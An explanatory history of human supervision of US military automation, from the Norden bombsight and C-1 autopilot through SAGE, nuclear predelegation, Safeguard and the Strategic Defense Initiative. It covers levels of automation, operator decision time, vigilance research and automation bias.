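# Human supervision of weapons and safety-critical automation in the US military, from autopilots to machine learning

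## What supervisory control means and why it is hard

In supervisory control, a person sets a machine's goals, watches it through a computer and steps in when needed. Airline pilots do this while an autopilot holds their course, as do operators in power stations and chemical plants. The US military has relied on supervisory control since the 1940s, first in bombers, later in missile defences, warships and fighter aircraft, and most recently with machine learning, which derives a program's behaviour from examples instead of written rules.

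Human supervision of a weapon involves two tasks, authorisation and monitoring. Authorisation is the human decision to permit the weapon's use against a target, a group of targets or an area. Monitoring is watching an automated system at work to notice and correct its errors. The two are easy to confuse because the same officer often does both at the same screen, but different people can do them, and at different times.

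### Both tasks in one engagement

An engagement is the sequence from choosing a target to firing on it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes the steps for Patriot, the Army's air and missile defence system, which Hawley studied for more than 35 years as an engineering psychologist. The radar detects an object and the system classifies it, for example as an aircraft or a ballistic missile. The crew then use outside information to determine what the object is and whose it is. One common aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio system that sends an aircraft a signal and reads its coded reply. Next, the crew apply the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when they may use force, to determine whether the object is hostile and a valid target. The decision to fire follows.

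What happens next depends on Patriot's operating mode. In semi-automatic mode the system does not fire until an operator authorises the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

In semi-automatic mode, the operator authorises each launch separately after the target has been identified, and can check the classification before doing so. In automatic mode, somebody authorised the shot earlier by allowing the system to run that way, perhaps before the target appeared on any screen. During the engagement, the operator can only monitor the system and call off the missile. Authorisation and monitoring can also happen in different places. Patriot crews watch the tracks, but according to Hawley, an Air Force headquarters above them holds the authority to engage.

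### Sheridan's idea and the ten levels

The term "supervisory control" comes from Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) traces his interest to space flight. A command to a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours to arrive, so nobody on the ground can steer it by hand. Sheridan proposed that people on the ground set the goals and a computer on board handle the moment-to-moment control.

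Controlling machines under the sea posed a similar problem. The Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's work on supervisory control, according to the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory that was developing a mechanical arm for an unmanned submersible. Sheridan's laboratory produced the report that later writers on automation cite most, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978). The 188-page report is about remotely operated vehicles that search the seabed and recover objects, not about firing weapons. In one of the laboratory's experimental systems, an operator taught a remote arm to take a nut off a bolt by storing a short list of commands to grip the nut, turn it half a circle and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread and the arm repeated the turn. Otherwise, it put the nut in a box. The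 operator could stop the arm or take over at any moment.

Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, explain the term by comparison with an office supervisor, who gives staff general directions. The staff turn these into detailed actions and report back in summary. In their strict definition of supervisory control, the computer acts on new information with "only blanket authorization" from the person. They divide the person's work into planning, instructing the computer, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring and intervening are separate because noticing a fault does not stop it. A lift attendant who sees a late passenger can press the "door open" button within a second, but an air defence operator who notices a doubtful track may lack the time, knowledge or authority to call off the shot.

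Supervisory control also shares a weakness with office management. A supervisor who sees the work only through the staff's summaries depends on them, and Sheridan and Hennessy accept that the human supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything happening in it.

Sheridan and Verplank's report is famous for a ten-level scale of automation. The version below follows Hawley and colleagues, who adapted it from Sheridan's 1992 book.

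| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help; the person does everything |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
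| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Levels 2 to 4 describe decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets or actions and leave the decision to a person. For weapons, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. The computer, display and operator may be identical at both levels, but if the operator does not respond because they are distracted, confused or disconnected, a level 5 weapon holds its fire and a level 6 weapon shoots. At level 7 and above, nobody has a chance to object before the launch.

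A single level on the scale can mislead, however, because different stages of the same engagement can be at very different levels. *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles* (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010) presents a later version of the scale, from a 2000 paper that Sheridan co-wrote, which covers four stages of work: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A Patriot operator in semi-automatic mode approves each shot, which is level 5, but the system has already classified the track by itself. If that classification is wrong, the operator is deciding whether to fire based on a false identification.

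The computer scientist Shneiderman (2020) objects to the scale because it makes every gain in automation look like a loss of human control. He proposes putting automation and human control on separate axes and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected. The levels remain useful for describing who must act before a weapon fires, but they do not measure how well that person understands the situation.

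### In, on and out of the loop

Military writers usually reduce the scale to three phrases. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves, as at level 5. With a human on the loop, the system fires unless a person stops it, as at level 6. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running.

The Pentagon, the US defence department (which has called itself the Department of War since September 2025), instead classifies weapons by who selects the target. Its directive on autonomous weapons defines these categories and sets different review requirements for them. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one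 whose operator can watch it and halt engagements.

The two vocabularies only partly overlap. A homing missile that steers itself to a ship chosen by its crew counts as semi-autonomous, even if nobody can watch it or call it back after launch. A missile battery that picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it counts as autonomous, although there is a human on the loop. Hawley reserves "autonomy" for systems in which people cannot intervene at all and would call the same battery "near-autonomous", so two officials who agree on how a weapon works can still disagree about whether it is autonomous.

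### How many seconds remain

Whether a person can stay in the loop depends first on decision time, the seconds or minutes left for human judgement after subtracting the time needed for detection, tracking and the interceptor's flight. In a simplified case, a missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little under the speed of sound, appears on radar at 25 km. The defenders must hit it before it comes within 5 km. Their interceptor flies at 900 metres per second, and the radar needs 10 seconds to establish a track.

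- The missile covers the 20 km between detection and the 5 km line in 20,000 ÷ 300 = 66.7 seconds.
- Tracking takes 10 seconds.
- The interceptor needs 5,000 ÷ 900 = 5.6 seconds to reach the 5 km line.
- The person has what is left: 66.7 − 10 − 5.6, or about 51 seconds.

At 900 metres per second, the attacking missile covers the same 20 km in 22.2 seconds. Tracking and the interceptor's flight take as long as before, which leaves less than 7 seconds to decide. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by a factor of more than seven, because these fixed delays now take up most of the total. At about 1,290 metres per second, there is no time left to decide.

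These figures favor the defender because they assume a single missile, an operator who is already looking at the right track, and an interceptor that launches at once and at full speed. If four slow missiles arrive together and one operator must judge each in turn, the operator has less than 13 seconds for each instead of 51. An extra 10 km of radar range adds 33 seconds at the lower missile speed but only 11 at the higher.

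An operator with 51 seconds can read the display, check the IFF reply and perhaps call a headquarters, but one with 7 seconds can do little except accept or refuse what the computer proposes. Hawley considers ballistic missile engagements too complex and too brief for humans to take part directly, and expects that a mass attack would overwhelm operators who tried to control every shot. The usual answer is to authorise engagements in advance and put the human on the loop. This saves seconds but leaves the person monitoring, which people do badly.

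### Why watching is hard

The evidence for this goes back to the Second World War, when British airborne radar observers on long flights over the Bay of Biscay looked for the small blips made by German submarines. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a National Research Council study of tank crews, reports that the observers missed more and more blips as a flight went on, even though they were trained and motivated. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate.

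Mackworth built a test that simplified the job. Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes a 6-inch pointer that moved round a plain white surface like a clock hand, one step each second. Twelve times in 20 minutes it skipped a step, and the participant had to report the skip. Participants watched for one hour, two hours, or two half-hours with a half-hour break between them. Detection dropped after the first 30 minutes and stayed low. Shalev calls the decline drastic. The National Research Council chapter puts it at about 10 percent after half an hour, followed by a slower fall over the rest of a two-hour session.

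Some of Mackworth's variations bear directly on military consoles. A break restored performance completely. Adding a display that showed an aircraft supposedly entering a danger zone, where participants knew to expect more signals, made no difference. Performance improved sharply after a telephone message urged them to try harder. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of some 75 years of this research, attributes this improvement to the interruption and finds that urging people to pay attention had no effect. If so, rest periods and feedback on performance should help a missile crew more than a reminder of how much is at stake.

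Psychologists still dispute why watchers come to miss more signals. Watchers may become less able to tell a signal from the background, or they may grow more cautious and want stronger evidence before reporting anything. Two studies published in 1963 reached opposite conclusions on this point, and the 2025 review describes the disagreement as unresolved. It adds a simpler possibility, that watchers stop paying attention for a while because they look away, daydream or fall asleep.

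It is also unclear how far the results of a clock test apply to supervising a weapon. The National Research Council chapter cites experiments with complicated displays, where a signal could appear in any of 6 to 36 places. Performance hardly declined over several hours, although the watchers still missed signals throughout. Practice can help too. In one experiment, people who had drilled a task until it became automatic showed no decline. But detection gets worse as signals become rarer and less regular. Mackworth's participants had a skip to report every couple of minutes, whereas an operator supervising a well-made weapon may wait months for its first serious error, which will probably look like an ordinary track. Hawley and colleagues accept that even highly motivated operators can watch a source on which little happens for only about half an hour. They also doubt the common remedy of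 making operators keep a log, because people can write entries without thinking about what they mean.

Supervising automation would be difficult even for a person who never tired. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge noted that designers automate a task because they expect the machine to do it better than a person, then ask a person to make sure the machine is doing it properly. In Hawley and colleagues' account of her argument, the supervisor needs a high level of expertise to know what correct behaviour looks like. Yet automation takes away the daily practice through which operators acquire and keep that expertise. Bainbridge suspected that the supervisors of her day were relying on skills from their earlier years of manual work, and asked where their successors would get them.

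She also pointed out that an automatic controller can hide a developing fault. The controller keeps correcting for the drift, so the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate, and the person takes over when the situation is already bad. Regular simulator sessions are the standard remedy for lost skills, but instructors cannot simulate a fault that nobody has thought of. Hawley and colleagues also cite experiments in which more reliable automation did more harm when it failed.

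Supervisory control is hard partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In one experiment that Chen and colleagues describe, about half the participants followed a wrong diagnosis from an automated aid. Operators who have seen a system fail may make the opposite error, distrusting it long afterwards and wasting time on unnecessary checks. Sheridan and Hennessy observe that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, regardless of how reliable it is. Automation bias affects authorisation as much as monitoring. If an operator approves whatever the computer proposes, the weapon is nominally at level 5, but in practice the computer makes the choice.

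## The Norden bombsight and the C-1 autopilot, 1941–1945

In June 1914 the American aviator Lawrence Sperry demonstrated an early automatic pilot, a gyroscopic stabiliser, at a flying safety contest near Paris. He flew past the judges with his hands off the controls while his mechanic stood on the wing, and the aircraft stayed level. American heavy bombers of the Second World War carried more capable autopilots, including the Minneapolis-Honeywell C-1, which could take steering instructions from the Norden bombsight. Once the bombardier had lined up the target, the bombsight and autopilot flew the aircraft to the release point and dropped the bombs.

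A spinning gyroscope resists any change in the direction of its axis. If its mounting lets it swing freely, the axis keeps pointing the same way while the aircraft rolls, pitches or turns around it. The angle between the axis and the aircraft shows how far the aircraft has strayed. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Honeywell C-1 Autopilot*, the C-1 had two gyroscopes. One near the aircraft's centre of gravity detected roll and pitch, and the other, in the base of the bombsight, detected turns.

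A sliding electrical contact converted each angle into a voltage called the error signal. An amplifier strengthened the signal and passed it to a servo, a motor that pulled on the cables to the rudder, elevators or ailerons. As the aircraft swung back, the error signal shrank and the servo returned the control surface to neutral.

The pilot had to tune this loop in flight. A "ratio" knob set how much correction the servo applied for a given error. At a ratio of two, a one-degree swing of the nose brought two degrees of rudder. The aircraft came back slowly if the ratio was too low, and overshot and began to rock from side to side if it was too high. Crews turned the knob up until the rocking started and then backed it off. On the rudder, a damper added correction when the nose was swinging fast, so the C-1 responded to the speed of a deviation as well as its size.

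The autopilot had no independent check on its gyroscopes. If the gyroscope that sensed roll tilted, the servos would hold the wings at the same angle. The crew had to notice the error from the other instruments, and the pilot could overpower the servos by hand.

### The bomb run

A bomb released at high altitude travels a long way forward before it lands, so the bombardier's problem is how far short of the target to let go. The Army Air Forces Board's *Handbook for Bombardiers* (1944) sets out the arithmetic. The aircraft's speed over the ground, multiplied by the bomb's time of fall, gives the distance the aircraft covers while the bomb is in the air. Air resistance makes the bomb lag behind the aircraft by a distance called the trail, which the bombardier subtracts. The result, divided by the altitude, is the tangent of the "dropping angle", the angle between straight down and the line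 to the target at the correct moment of release. With round numbers for a heavy bomber:

- The aircraft flies at 20,000 feet and covers 350 feet of ground per second, about 240 miles per hour. Its bombs take 37 seconds to fall.
- In that time it travels 350 × 37 = 12,950 feet.
- With a trail of 1,200 feet, the bombs land 11,750 feet ahead of the release point.
- 11,750 ÷ 20,000 = 0.59, the tangent of about 30 degrees.

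At this height, a release one second late puts the bombs 350 feet past the target, and a 5 percent error in the ground speed moves them by about 650 feet. The Norden sight reduced both errors by measuring the ground speed from the target's apparent motion and by releasing the bombs automatically.

1. Before the run, the bombardier took the bomb's time of fall and trail from printed tables and set them on the sight. The pilot trimmed the aircraft and engaged the autopilot.
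2. The pilot handed over the steering. The bombardier engaged a clutch that linked the sight to the autopilot, and from then on the aircraft banked and turned when he turned the course knobs on the sight. The pilot still looked after speed and height.
3. The bombardier found the target in the telescope and put the crosshairs on it. If a side wind was pushing the aircraft off its track, the target slid away from the fore-and-aft hair. He turned the knobs until it stopped sliding, which left the aircraft pointing slightly into the wind.
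4. He then adjusted the rate at which the telescope tilted, until the other hair stayed on the target too. Inside the sight, a roller rested on a spinning disc and turned faster the further it sat from the centre. The bombardier's adjustment moved the roller. When the hair stopped drifting, the roller's speed matched the ground speed, and the mechanism had the dropping angle.
5. The telescope went on tilting towards the vertical as the target came closer. When its angle equalled the dropping angle, the sight released the bombs. The bombardier then gave control back to the pilot, as Zabecki describes in a short account of the procedure.

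Without the link to the autopilot, the bombardier had to pass each correction to the pilot by intercom or through a needle on the instrument panel. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Bombing as a Technical Problem*, small corrections were very hard to convey by intercom even in training, and harder still in combat. In the 1950s, ground computers steered interceptors on a similar principle.

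The time available for steps 3 and 4 depended on when the bombardier first saw the target. With the telescope tilted 70 degrees forward, a bombardier at 20,000 feet could see a point 55,000 feet (a little over ten miles) ahead. In the example above, that left about two minutes before release. If haze hid the target until it was five miles away, he had about 42 seconds.

Commanders on the ground chose the target, and the bombardier recognised it, entered the settings and corrected for the wind. The bombsight and autopilot did most of the flying and timed the release. In modern terms there was a human in the loop, because no bombs fell unless the bombardier had armed the release. He or the pilot could also call off the drop until the bombs fell. Automating the timing made sense because pressing a button half a second late would have moved the impact point 175 feet. But the sight could not tell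 one object from another. It would track a decoy or the wrong factory as precisely as the right one, and only the bombardier could notice the mistake.

### Dropping on the leader

Bombers flew in tight formations so that their guns could cover one another against German fighters, but a formation could not hold together if every bombardier steered his own aircraft. During 1943 the Eighth Air Force, the American bomber force in England, began having the lead crew aim for the whole formation. The other pilots kept their positions, and their crews released their bombs when they saw the leader's fall. In many of these aircraft, a "togglier", a crewman who released the bombs with a switch, eventually replaced the trained bombardier.

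Skilled bombardiers were scarce, and having crews drop when the leader dropped put the best of them where they mattered most. It also meant that the crews' errors were no longer independent. When each crew aimed for itself, one bombardier's mistake wasted one load of bombs, and the mistakes of several partly cancelled out. Under the new practice, a leader who picked the wrong landmark or set the wrong altitude misdirected everyone. The crews behind still released their bombs by hand, so each had a person in the loop, but that person judged only whether the leader had dropped.

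The practice also limited how accurate a raid could be. If an aircraft flew 1,200 feet to one side of the leader and dropped at the same moment, its bombs landed about 1,200 feet from the leader's, even if the leader's aim was perfect. Each second of delay carried the bombs another 350 feet in the direction of flight. The formation's bombs therefore fell in a pattern roughly the size of the formation, and only some of them could hit a small target.

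O'Mara (2011) argues in *The socio-technical construction of precision bombing* that the Army's early experience over Germany led it to revise its bombing doctrine and redefine precision as a property of the whole system. Under that definition, commanders could call a raid precise if enough of the bomb pattern covered the target, even though most of the crews had not aimed their bombs.

### Accuracy in practice and in combat

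Before the war, the Army Air Forces trained a small number of crews to a high standard on practice ranges. Their results led to talk of "pin point" and "pickle barrel" bombing, the idea that a bombardier could hit a barrel from high altitude. The US Strategic Bombing Survey, a wartime commission of civilians and officers, studied the bombing of Germany. Its summary report of September 1945, reprinted in Air University Press' *The United States Strategic Bombing Surveys* (1987), states that only about 20 percent of the bombs aimed at precision targets fell within 1,000 feet (300 metres) of the aiming point. A circle of that radius covers 72 acres, so even a bomb that landed inside it could miss the target.

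The Army's planners had early warning of this. The Eighth Air Force flew its first raid in August 1942, and that year's war plan, *AWPD 42 Tab C*, reports average errors of 390 to 2,890 feet on the force's first missions. The planners expected the long-run average to be about 1,000 feet, roughly 1.5 times the error of similar units at target practice. That implies a practice error of around 670 feet, too large to hit a barrel reliably.

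Bombing in 1943 was less accurate than the plan assumed. Air & Space Forces Magazine gives an average error of 1,200 feet and says that only 16 percent of bombs fell within 1,000 feet of the aiming point. The magazine treats the second figure as a consequence of the first, but the two are inconsistent. If the bombs were normally distributed around the aiming point, an average error of 1,200 feet would put about 42 percent of them within 1,000 feet. The average may exclude the largest misses, or it may measure the centre of each formation's pattern instead of the individual bombs. Either way, the percentage is the better guide to where the bombs fell.

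The practice figure gives a rough idea of how much of this was due to the machines. Crews on a practice range were not under fire, so most of the 670-foot error came from the equipment and the people using it. The planners estimated that combat added about half as much again. Accuracy also varied more than sevenfold among the early missions, although the crews used the same type of sight, so conditions and crews must explain much of the variation.

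The Survey attributes the poor accuracy partly to cloud, fog, smoke screens and industrial haze, which hid targets from a sight that depended on the bombardier's eye. Fighters forced the bombers into formations that restricted their manoeuvres. Anti-aircraft fire made commanders keep the time over the target short, although the sight worked best on a long, steady approach. The Survey also cites the limited time for training crews once the war had begun. Accuracy peaked in February 1945, when 70 percent of bombs fell within the 1,000-foot circle. The basic design of the sight and autopilot had changed little since 1943, so most of the improvement must have come from other causes, such as better-trained lead crews and weaker opposition. Because February was a single best month, its figure may also owe a good deal to the weather and the choice of targets.

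Crew error and machine error are harder to separate. The Army Air Forces Board lists ten reasons why bombs might fall short, some mechanical, such as a roller slipping on its disc or a telescope cable of the wrong length, and others human, such as a wrong altitude setting or a poorly matched tracking rate. The bombardier also had to keep the sight's gyroscope upright by watching a bubble like the one in a spirit level. According to the handbook, an error of one bubble length tilts the aim by two degrees, or 35 feet for every 1,000 feet of altitude. At 20,000 feet that is 700 feet, as much as the average error in practice. Such an error could be due to a careless bombardier or to a design that was too difficult for a cold and frightened one to use accurately.

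*The bombsight war* (Searle, 1989) faults the Norden's design by comparing it with a rival sight from Sperry Gyroscope. Searle argues that the Sperry sight responded faster because its servos were fully electronic, that it was much simpler to learn, and that it was at least as accurate with a fairly inexperienced bombardier. If he is right, it would have suited an air force that was training crews in a hurry. But the Sperry sight also needed a visible target and a steady run, so the comparison does little to explain the larger losses of accuracy.

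### What became of the pilot

The aircraft's commander did not steer it during the two minutes over the target, the most dangerous part of the flight. In *The problem with pilots*, Schultz (2018), a retired Air Force colonel who flew the U-2 spy plane, treats this sort of change as part of a longer history in which aircraft came to demand more than pilots' bodies and senses could handle. Pilots suffocated at high altitude, blacked out in tight turns and spun into the ground after losing their bearings in cloud. Physicians and engineers responded with protective equipment, and with instruments and automation to do what pilots could not do reliably. In Schultz's account, the pilot's job changed from flying by feel to managing machines that did much of the flying.

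The C-1 fits that description well. It did not tire, and it corrected small deviations before a person would notice them. But Schultz does not think engineers understood the people they were designing for. In an interview for the Army War College, *The Man in the Machine*, he says they tried to treat pilots as standard packages, although pilots vary greatly in body and mind. He borrows the historian I. B. Holley's phrase "design hubris" for the assumption that people will adapt to whatever engineers build. The Norden bombsight, which performed well on practice ranges but poorly under fire, is a fair example.

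O'Mara, also a retired Air Force colonel, focuses in *Rise of the War Machines* (2022) more on how the pilot, navigator, bombardier and machines shared control than on the pilot's limitations, though he does not present this as a rebuttal of Schultz. His earlier dissertation describes a conflict that arose because the autopilot let the bombardier fly the aircraft, which made it unclear who was in charge of the system as a whole. The Army settled the matter by rank and doctrine. The pilot remained in command whoever was steering, so on this view automation took over only part of the pilot's manual work.

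The two accounts are compatible, but O'Mara's explains the bomb run better. The pilot voluntarily gave the steering to another crew member for a limited time and could take it back by using physical force on the controls. The F-16's automatic collision-avoidance system, introduced about seventy years later, instead takes the controls from a pilot who has failed to react.

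## Computers in continental defence: SAGE, Safeguard and the Strategic Defense Initiative

The Norden bombsight steered a bomber from on board, but in the 1950s the US Air Force built a network of ground computers that steered fighters by radio, sometimes from hundreds of miles away. The network, called SAGE (Semi-Automatic Ground Environment), began operating in 1958 to defend North America against Soviet bombers. Later defences were meant to stop ballistic missiles, whose warheads travel more than twenty times as fast as a bomber.

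Before SAGE, radar crews telephoned in the position of each aircraft, and plotters marked it by hand on a transparent board. A mass raid would have produced more reports than they could plot. The Air Force commissioned MIT's Lincoln Laboratory to automate the work, according to the Federation of American Scientists' overview, *Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE)*. *The SAGE Air Defense System* (Jacobs, 1986) follows the project from Whirlwind, an early MIT computer, through a trial network called the Cape Cod System.

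### How SAGE guided an interception

Each radar site converted its echoes into digital messages and sent them by telephone line to a direction centre, a windowless concrete building with two identical IBM computers. One computer ran the sector's air defence while the other was on standby. The active computer put the reports from all the radars on one map and joined successive echoes into tracks, each with a position, speed and heading. The Computer History Museum's *A SAGE Defense* reports 23 linked sites across the United States and Canada.

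Operators sat at consoles and selected aircraft on the screen with a light gun, a pistol-shaped device with a light sensor in its barrel. The computer drew the aircraft symbols one after another, too fast for the eye to separate. When it drew the symbol under the gun, the sensor detected the flash and sent back a pulse. The computer identified the selected aircraft by matching the pulse to the symbol it was drawing at that instant. The operator could then ask for information about the aircraft or give it an identification number.

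One team watched for new tracks and corrected the computer when it lost or confused old ones. Another compared each track with the flight plans that airlines and military units had filed. If a track matched no plan, an officer could send a fighter to look at the aircraft. Weapons directors chose which fighter or missile to use, and the computer calculated a course to meet the target and revised it as the target moved.

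In the F-106, the most advanced of the interceptors, a data link fed these steering commands into the autopilot, as the Norden bombsight had done with the bombardier's corrections. The pilot took off manually, monitored the flight and could disconnect the link. Near the target, the pilot locked the fighter's own radar on to it and held down the trigger to give consent to fire. An onboard computer then determined the moment of release.

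BOMARC, an unmanned interceptor with a range of a few hundred miles, had no pilot to give or withhold that consent. A rocket launched it vertically, and two ramjets carried it at well over twice the speed of sound while the direction centre steered it by radio. It dived on the target over the last few miles, guided by its own radar. The last person to judge whether an aircraft was hostile therefore did so from a console, without having seen it.

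That person had time to check a target before firing. Suppose a direction centre detected a bomber 300 miles from a BOMARC base and had to destroy it 100 miles out. At 550 miles per hour, the bomber would take about 22 minutes to fly the 200 miles between those points, and the missile would need about 5 minutes to climb and reach it. That would leave about 17 minutes to track the aircraft, identify it and decide whether to fire, which was enough time to telephone an airfield about a missing flight plan.

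SAGE's operators relied on the computer to track aircraft correctly. If it joined the echoes of two aircraft into one track, the identification team would be comparing flight plans with a course that no aircraft had flown. Operators could check the raw radar returns, but they would have had little time to do so during a large raid. SAGE never faced a real attack, so nobody knows how often its crews would have caught such errors. The Computer History Museum notes that the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles by the time the network was complete in 1963.

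### Who could release nuclear air-defence weapons

Many of the weapons SAGE directed were nuclear. BOMARC could carry a nuclear warhead, and some fighters carried Genie, an unguided nuclear rocket whose blast compensated for its inaccuracy. The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) describes American war plans of the period that called for using thousands of air-defence weapons against a Soviet bomber attack.

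Authority to use nuclear weapons belonged to the president, but President Dwight Eisenhower gave some of it to military commanders in advance, a practice known as predelegation. He began with air defence in the mid-1950s, according to the National Security Archive (2001). On 19 April 1956 he approved the key document, which authorised the "expenditure" of atomic weapons in the air defence of the United States and its territories. Commanders could therefore order nuclear weapons fired at incoming bombers without first reaching the White House. They also had a 1952 policy statement on when to intercept and engage hostile aircraft.

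Eisenhower later extended advance authority beyond air defence. The Los Angeles Times' *Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show* dates this step to 1957. It also reports that a 1959 Joint Chiefs of Staff memo allowed commanders to use the authority only when the "urgency of time and circumstances" clearly ruled out a specific decision by the president. In the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*, the Joint Chiefs told the Atlantic commander that these wider instructions left the 1956 air-defence authority unchanged.

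The President and the Bomb's *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons* (draft) analyses a draft of the wider authorisation. The draft authorisation ruled out nuclear weapons against minor attacks and limited the size and number of those a commander could use, but it left the commander to judge whether there was time to consult the president. In air defence, a commander would have based that judgement largely on the tracks on SAGE's screens, so a serious tracking error could have affected both the decision that the country was under attack and the choice of targets.

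Authorisation in SAGE had several layers. The president had approved a category of use years earlier, a commander would decide that an attack had begun, and a weapons director would assign a weapon to one track. Only the weapons director dealt with a particular aircraft. This arrangement depended on bombers being slow, because people needed minutes to judge tracks one at a time.

### Safeguard: one decision for a whole battle

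Safeguard, the Army's first operational defence against long-range ballistic missiles, gave them far less. It protected a field of American nuclear missiles in North Dakota and was fully operational only from late 1975 to early 1976. It used two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor, the long-range Spartan and the short-range Sprint, in sequence:

1. A large radar near the Canadian border detected warheads coming over the Arctic and calculated where they would land.
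2. A second radar, close to the interceptors, tracked them more precisely. The computer decided which objects to engage and assigned a Spartan to each.
3. The Spartan flew out above the atmosphere, steered by radio from the ground, and exploded near its target on command. There is no air in space to carry a blast wave, so its very large warhead did its damage mainly with X-rays.
4. Surviving warheads fell into the atmosphere along with any decoys. Air resistance slows a light decoy more than a heavy warhead, so the radar could now tell them apart.
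5. The computer launched Sprints, which accelerated hard enough to reach the remaining warheads within seconds and destroyed them with smaller nuclear explosions.

People made one decision in this sequence, at the start. According to Hawley, the crew needed authorization to begin the engagement process, and the computer then ran the battle. He classes Safeguard as near-autonomous, which implies that its operators could still overrule the computer on a particular track.

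The Sprint stage shows why the designers did not rely on that. A long-range missile's warhead arrives at about 7 kilometres per second. Suppose air resistance had exposed the decoys by the time the warhead was 60 km up, and the Sprint had to hit it at 15 km. On a path 23 degrees from the horizontal, the warhead travelled about 115 km between those heights in 16 seconds. If the Sprint needed 10 seconds to reach the warhead, 6 seconds were left to sort the objects, assign the interceptors and launch, perhaps for dozens of warheads at once. Waiting for the atmosphere to reveal the decoys used up the time when a person might have checked the result.

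Hawley thinks this much automation was reasonable for Safeguard. The system was built to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where the risk of misidentifying a track was smaller than at the heights where aircraft fly. In a nuclear war, commanders would also have tolerated risks they would never accept in peacetime. With the green light, people decided whether the country was really under attack, the one question they could answer better than the computer, while there was still some time to consider it. The Army later reused Safeguard's engagement logic in Patriot, which operates among friendly aircraft. A later section describes the results.

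Safeguard closed because a treaty with the Soviet Union limited each country to one site, a large attack could have overwhelmed the few interceptors allowed there, and Congress stopped paying for the system within months of its completion. Its automation had little to do with the closure.

### The Strategic Defense Initiative and the missing president

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), explored defences that would attack missiles at every stage of flight, including defences with weapons in orbit. The most valuable stage to attack was the boost phase, while the rocket engines are burning, because the flame is easy to see from space and destroying one rocket destroys all its warheads and decoys before they separate.

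The boost phase of a long-range missile lasts about three to five minutes. Suppose the engines burn for 180 seconds. If satellites take 40 seconds to confirm the launch and an orbiting interceptor needs 100 seconds to arrive, 40 seconds are left for a decision. A missile designed to burn out in 80 seconds would leave no time to decide, and even a laser, which needs no flight time, would have to start firing almost at once. Safeguard's crews could have had several minutes between the first warning and the first interceptor launch, but in a boost-phase defence a computer might have to decide even whether a war had begun.

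Questioned by senators on the Foreign Relations Committee in April 1984, administration officials accepted that the first response to an attack might have to be automatic. Senator Paul Tsongas asked whether anyone had told the president that he was out of the decision, and George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser, answered that he himself had not. The president could still have authorised the defence in advance, as Eisenhower had done with air-defence weapons. But Eisenhower had delegated to commanders, who could refuse to fire if the evidence looked wrong.

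### Could anyone trust the software?

Delegating the decision to software raised the question of whether the software would work. David Parnas, who had researched software engineering for more than 20 years, including work on programs for military aircraft, sat on the SDI organisation's panel on computing for battle management. He resigned in June 1985 and published the eight essays he had submitted with his resignation. In *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, Parnas (1985) says he objected because nobody could have good reason to trust this particular program, not because he opposed defence work in general.

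He starts from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A small change in the load on a bridge produces a small change in how far it bends, so an engineer who tests a few loads can trust the values in between. A tiny change in a program's input can send it down a different branch, so testing a few inputs doesn't give the same assurance. Testing every case is impossible for a large program. Fifty independent yes-or-no conditions give 2⁵⁰ combinations, about 1.1 quadrillion, and a computer testing a million a second would need roughly 36 years.

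Programmers usually get around this by using a program, finding its faults and repairing them. Parnas describes programmers flying by helicopter to Navy ships to fix software, and debugging notes on the walls of computer trucks in Vietnam. He argues that a missile defence could not go through this process:

- Nobody could test it under realistic conditions before the war it was meant for.
- The war would be too short for programmers to repair anything, and would leave people little chance to intervene.
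- The designers would have to guess at the characteristics of enemy missiles and decoys, and the enemy could change these on the day.
- The attack might destroy or jam any part of the network, so nobody could predict which computers and sensors would still be working.
- The program would have to meet strict deadlines under a load that nobody could calculate in advance.

Parnas did not think backup systems would solve the problem. He had seen software handle failures well only when the failures were predictable, rare and independent of one another, and when the system had spare capacity and could miss a deadline without lasting harm. None of these conditions would hold in a nuclear attack. He also did not expect artificial intelligence or mathematical proofs of correctness to solve the problem.

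Other computer scientists thought Parnas had claimed too much. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a note in the files of the artificial intelligence pioneer John McCarthy, replies that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. A draft *Statement on SDI* (1985) from the same files, addressed to colleagues who called the software impossible, concedes that computer systems had failed in the space program. The point about verification is correct but answers only part of Parnas's argument. A proof shows that a program does what its specification requires. If the enemy's decoys behave in ways the specification does not cover, a program proved correct can still shoot at the wrong objects.

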